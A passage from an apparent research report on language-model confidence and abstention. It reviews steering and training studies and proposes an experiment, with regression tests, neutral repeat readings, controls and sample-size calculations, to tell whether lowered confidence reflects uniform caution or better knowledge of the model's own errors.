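| Strongest towards high confidence | 93.0 | 49.9 | 43.1 | 53.7% |
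| Difference | 59.5 | 30.1 | 29.4 | 50.6% |

Low-confidence steering made the model far more cautious but only slightly selective about which questions it declined. If steering changed only whether the model answered, the model had been right on about 51% of the questions it stopped answering, compared with 59% of those it answered under both conditions. The questions it stopped answering were therefore only slightly harder for it on average. Choosing 33.5 of the 93 questions at random would have given 18.0 right answers, about two fewer than the model's own selection.

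These overall rates don't show which questions switched first. The most uncertain ones would switch first even if confidence fell by the same amount on every question. Suppose a model declines whenever its confidence is below 50%, and its confidence in four answers is 90%, 70%, 55% and 20%. Subtracting 10 points from each makes it also decline the question at 55%, and subtracting 25 adds the one at 70%. To find evidence of better selection, researchers would need to show that wrong answers lost more confidence than right ones that started at the same level.

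In the paper's statistical analysis, 67% of steering's effect on abstention went through a shift in confidence from declining to the real answers, and 26% through a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it appears. "Confidence" in declining is the probability of choosing the fifth option, and the model always chose its most probable option, so it declined exactly when that option was more probable than every real answer. A measure based on the difference between these probabilities is bound to explain most of the change in abstention, even if the steering vector acts directly on the preference for declining.

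In a later experiment on Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran separated stated confidence from token probabilities. The steering vectors for the two signals partly overlapped, so he removed the shared part from each. In a test on 200 questions, steering towards low confidence with the remaining stated-confidence vector still raised abstention. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model declined only about 15% of questions without steering. The remaining token-probability vector also changed abstention.

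Together, the two experiments are good evidence that internal signals linked to confidence can cause a model to decline to answer, but they don't show that a stronger signal makes it decline the right questions. This agrees with earlier steering tests by Dong and colleagues, in which models became more willing to act with little change in their ability to judge when they should.

### The same mechanism at different sizes

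Most of these studies cover models of one size or compare models from different families:

| Study | Models | Measures of the intervention's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | ECE, and Brier at 3B |
| Miao and Ungar | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | Average confidence, ECE, Brier, mean absolute error |
| Joshi and colleagues | Phi-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B | ECE, largest calibration gap, accuracy |
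| Kumaran and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, Magistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 27B | Stated confidence |
| *Causal Evidence* | Gemma 3 27B | Abstention, accuracy when answering |
| Kumaran | Gemma 4 31B | Abstention |

Zhao and colleagues provide the closest comparison of one mechanism across sizes. They repeated their search on Qwen2.5-7B and again found mostly late components of the same type. Nine of the top ten were shared between two sets of questions. Steering these components lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068, while the best result in the 3-billion-parameter version was a drop from 0.492 to 0.111. The overconfidence circuit therefore seems to work similarly at both sizes. But both models are small, and without AUROC we can't tell whether the larger one has a better signal about its errors or just a different starting level.

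Kumaran and colleagues found the confidence signal after the answer in models of 7, 24 and 27 billion parameters, although one of their tests didn't work as expected in Magistral. This suggests that small models can form one too. However, the three models come from different developers, and the experiments show more about where the signal is than about how well it tracks errors.

Models of similar size can also differ a great deal internally, even within one family. In Gemma 3 27B, the steering vectors for stated confidence and token probabilities had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at the layer where the later decision was easiest to predict. In Gemma 4 31B, it was between 0.35 and 0.48 across the corresponding layers. Someone comparing one small model with one large one could easily mistake a difference that large for an effect of scale.

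## What experiment would separate the two readings at each model size?

To distinguish uniform caution from better self-knowledge, a researcher has to change a model's confidence while keeping its answers fixed, and do this at several sizes within one model family. Each existing study covers only part of this.

The design below is this report's proposal. It takes fixed answers from Kim and Kang, shuffled training targets from Cacioli, and its main test from medical statistics, where researchers check whether a new blood test improves on existing predictions. The combination, the neutral repeat reading, and the table of predictions are new.

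### The procedure

The researcher takes one model family, such as the Qwen2.5 chat models with 3, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, and adds a frontier model. Each model answers the same short factual questions once, and she grades the answers. She then measures only how confident each model is in those answers.

An experimenter can get a stated confidence for a fixed answer by inserting the answer into the model's reply and letting the model write only the probability. When Kim and Kang did this with models' own answers, 96.9% of the stated probabilities stayed exactly the same. The answer's wording must also stay the same, because on trivia questions, swapping one accepted form of a right answer for another raised stated confidence by 0.114 on average. With one form, the right answer got 0.074 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer, and with the other it got 0.019 less.

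The experimenter then makes one change at a time: a prompt that asks for caution, training that penalises misplaced confidence, or steering. She adjusts the wording, the amount of training or the steering strength so that average confidence falls by about the same amount at every size. Otherwise, a difference between sizes might only mean that one model responded more strongly to the change.

After training, the experimenter measures the model's confidence in the original answers. Cacioli suggests training a model to repeat its original answer word for word and add a confidence score, which would also keep its answers stable in use. The experimenter should train at least three copies at each size, because adding test questions can't show how much results vary between training runs.

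An outside researcher can usually change only the prompt of a frontier model. If the developer's interface doesn't let her write the start of the model's reply, she has to show the model the answer in a new message. This could change the result, since Kim and Kang cite evidence that chat models are more confident in their own answers than in the same answers attributed to the user. So she should repeat this version of the test on the open models.

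### The core test

The test asks whether confidence after the change helps predict which answers are right, once confidence before the change is known. It compares two regressions:

Before only: logit P(right) = α(before)

Before and after: logit P(right) = α(before) + β · after

α takes a separate value for each confidence number the model gave before the change. Token probabilities rarely repeat, so for them α is a smooth curve. A straight line would be too rigid, because a uniform shift can move some confidence levels more than others. The "after" scores could then seem informative only because they correct for the line's poor fit.

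Under a uniform shift, anyone who knows the old confidence can work out the new one, so adding it can't improve the prediction. The usual measure of improvement is the likelihood ratio statistic, which *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* describes as a way to test whether a new variable improves a model:

LR = 2 · (L_both − L_before)

L is the logarithm of the probability that a regression assigns to the observed right and wrong answers. If the new confidence adds nothing, LR exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large experiments.

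Suppose that after the change, a model gives a confidence of 0.80 to 60 answers, 48 of them right, and 0.30 to 40 answers, 12 of them right. If it gave 0.90 to all 100 before the change, LR is 25.7, which is strong evidence of added information. If it instead gave 0.95 to the same 60 answers and 0.85 to the other 40, LR is 0, because it had already separated the two groups.

β should also be positive, so that higher new confidence goes with more right answers. Running the test in reverse shows whether the change destroyed information. If the old confidence improves a prediction based on the new one, the model has stopped making a useful distinction.

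The researcher should choose this as her main test in advance. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) warns that testing a new predictor in a regression and then testing the change in AUROC on the same data often gives conflicting conclusions. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) replies that the simulations behind this criticism of AUROC misused one of the tests. Either way, running both tests and reporting the more favourable one would be a mistake. AUROC is still useful for describing the size of a gain.

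### Why a repeat reading is needed

The core test can show a gain when only random noise has changed. Suppose a model's underlying signal is, on average, one standard deviation higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and each reading adds noise with the same standard deviation as the signal. One reading has an AUROC of 0.69, but the average of two has an AUROC of 0.72 because averaging cancels some of the noise.

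*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and neither affects the other. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the relationship, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat left a false relationship in 92% of 10,000 simulations of 120 days each. A larger sample makes this error more likely because it makes the leftover relationship easier to detect.

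The researcher therefore needs a neutral repeat, which is another reading of confidence after a change that shouldn't affect self-knowledge. Asking again in the same words would often produce the same number, so the repeat has to vary something:

- For a caution prompt, she uses a neutral prompt of similar length and form.
- For steering, she adds a random vector of the same size.
- For training, she trains a copy on the same questions and answers without confidence scores.

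She then compares how much each reading adds to the original one:

excess gain = L(before and after) − L(before and neutral repeat)

Both regressions have the same number of terms, so neither fits better just because it is more flexible. She can calculate a margin of error for the difference by resampling the questions many times. A positive excess gain means the change added more than another noisy reading would.

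The change can still produce a false gain by making the readings less noisy. To check for this, she can replace the original reading with an average of ten neutral ones. If the excess gain shrinks towards zero, it came mostly from noise.

### When stated confidence is stuck at one value

If a model gives every answer the same confidence, the regression has nothing to control for, and any information in the later scores counts as new. In Cacioli's work, Gemma 3 4B came close to this, with 97.7% of its original confidence scores at the top of the scale.

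But the model contained other information about those answers. The entropy of its first-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, had an AUROC of 0.701. Linear probes on its activations had AUROCs of 0.619 to 0.837, depending on where Cacioli took the activations. Training raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.774, which is within the range of the probes. The model may therefore have learned to express in its stated confidence a signal it already contained, but the comparison is inexact because its answers also changed.

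With an open model, the researcher can measure stated confidence more finely by averaging all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. She should also add the original model's token probabilities, P(True) and a probe trained on separate questions to the "before" regression. If the new stated confidence adds information beyond the old stated confidence but not beyond these signals, the model has become better at expressing information it already had. This would still help a user who sees only the stated number. For a frontier model, agreement among repeated answers can partly replace the signals the researcher can't access.

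### How the prompt can create a false gain

Token probabilities can also show a large gain just because the researcher reads them under a different prompt. In Kim and Kang's tests, the probabilities ranked the same answers much better after the prompt that had produced those answers than after a bare question. A researcher running the core test could mistake that difference for new information.

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Kim and Kang added its instructions in steps, with the word "Guess:" always in front of the answer:

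| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give a short guess accounted for most of the rise in AUROC. Asking for a probability raised the average score by 0.069 but barely changed AUROC, so someone who looked only at the average could mistake that increase for a change in how well the scores identified the model's errors.

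The problem remains in larger models. Switching from the bare question to the full prompt raised AUROC by 0.269 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.295 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.288 for Qwen2.5-72B. The short-guess instruction also affected models of similar size differently, raising AUROC by 0.060 for Mistral-7B and 0.225 for Qwen2.5-7B.

If the researcher uses training or steering, she can keep the entire prompt the same. If she uses a caution prompt, the wording has to change, so the original and neutral prompts should ask for the same kind of answer and the same probability, leaving out only the request for caution. She also has to refit any correction for each prompt. When Kim and Kang fitted Platt scaling under the full prompt and applied it after the bare question, the Brier score was 0.128 worse than with a correction fitted after the bare question.

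### Controls for other explanations

Each control below rules out a different mistake:

| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Match accuracy when comparing sizes | Treating a larger model's lower calibration error as self-knowledge when it only makes fewer mistakes |
| Withhold answers at random until coverage is equal | Treating fewer errors as better selection when the model only answers less often |
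| Train a copy on shuffled confidence targets | Crediting information in the targets for an effect of learning to write different numbers |
| Add another model's confidence to the regression | Mistaking a sense of general difficulty for knowledge of the model's own errors |
| Change the answer format | Mistaking a habit learned for one format for a general ability |
| Test subjects absent from training | Mistaking learned success rates for particular topics for a general ability |
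| Have people check the grader | Treating low confidence in wordy right answers as detection of errors |

The answers are fixed in this design, so accuracy doesn't change before and after, but it still differs between sizes. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* recommends reweighting each model's right and wrong answers by default, then checking the result on questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In its tests, the two methods agreed 79.2% of the time on whether matching reversed the original ranking.

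The other model in the difficulty control should be about as accurate as the tested model and come from a different family. If controlling for its confidence removes the excess gain, the tested model probably learned from the change which questions are generally hard. Adding each question's subject to both regressions also shows whether the gain reflects more than a different confidence level for each subject.

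Question format also matters when choosing a confidence signal. In Kim and Kang's tests, changing the prompt moved the AUROC gap between stated confidence and token probabilities by an average of 0.043 when models chose among lettered options and 0.189 when they wrote their answers. A result from multiple-choice questions therefore may not apply to open ones.

People should check the grades for both high- and low-confidence answers at every model size, because grading mistakes that vary with confidence or model size can distort the comparison.

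### How many answers are enough?

A few hundred answers can show that confidence carries some information, but they often can't show whether it improved. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give an approximate standard error for an AUROC of A, with R right and W wrong answers:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R · W)}

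Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

An AUROC of 0.60 measured on 200 right and 200 wrong answers has a standard error of 0.028, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.545 to 0.655. Halving the standard error requires four times as many answers.

Comparing AUROC between two separate sets takes even more answers. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a researcher needs 652 right and 652 wrong answers in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.70 to 0.75 with a one-sided test. The same formula gives 775 of each for a rise from 0.60 to 0.65, and about 4,900 of each for a rise from 0.60 to 0.62.

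Using the same answers before and after reduces these numbers, because an unusually easy or hard set affects both scores in the same way. The follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), uses this correlation to reduce the standard error of the difference. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.039 if the two scores are uncorrelated, so the rise is within the range of chance. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard error falls to about 0.018 and the rise is well outside that range.

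Detecting a difference in AUC takes more answers when confidence scores are coarse. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated that detecting a rise in AUC from 0.80 to 0.82 on paired data takes 909 cases per group with strongly correlated readings on a continuous scale and 3,709 with weakly correlated readings on a coarse one. A model that states its confidence in only a few round numbers is closer to the coarse scale.

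A reasonable target is 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers per model. With a correlation of 0.8, this gives about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in AUROC from 0.60 to 0.622. Comparing the gains of two model sizes is harder because both gains are uncertain, and the smallest detectable difference rises to about 0.03. A model that is right 95% of the time would need 20,000 questions to make 1,000 errors, so the shared set should include many hard questions. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong answers also gives every model the same accuracy in the test.

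Failing to find a gain doesn't show that the shift was uniform. The researcher should decide in advance on the smallest gain that would matter, such as 0.03 in AUROC, and conclude that the shift was close to uniform only if the margin of error excludes a gain that large.

### What each reading predicts

In this table, "excess gain" means that confidence after the change adds more than the neutral repeat does. In the mixed result, models have a real signal throughout, prompts change only its general level, and the effect of training depends on size.

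| Reading | Small models | Large models | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform caution | No excess gain; AUROC stays the same, even if it is near 0.5 | No excess gain; AUROC stays the same, even if it started higher | No excess gain; extra abstentions match a stricter cutoff on the old confidence |
| New knowledge of the model's own errors | Excess gain remains after adding hidden signals and another model's confidence | Excess gain remains after the same additions, whether or not it is larger | Excess gain remains after adding repeated answers and another model's confidence |
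| Better sense of general difficulty | Excess gain disappears after adding another model's confidence | Excess gain disappears after adding another model's confidence | Excess gain disappears after adding another model's confidence |
| Better expression of an existing signal | Excess gain in stated confidence disappears after adding hidden signals | The same, with a smaller gain if stated confidence was already informative | Excess gain disappears after adding agreement among repeated answers |
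| Mixed result | AUROC above 0.5; no excess gain from prompts; training improves only the sense of difficulty | AUROC above 0.5; no excess gain from prompts; training adds knowledge of the model's own errors | AUROC above 0.5; no excess gain from prompts; outsiders can't test training |
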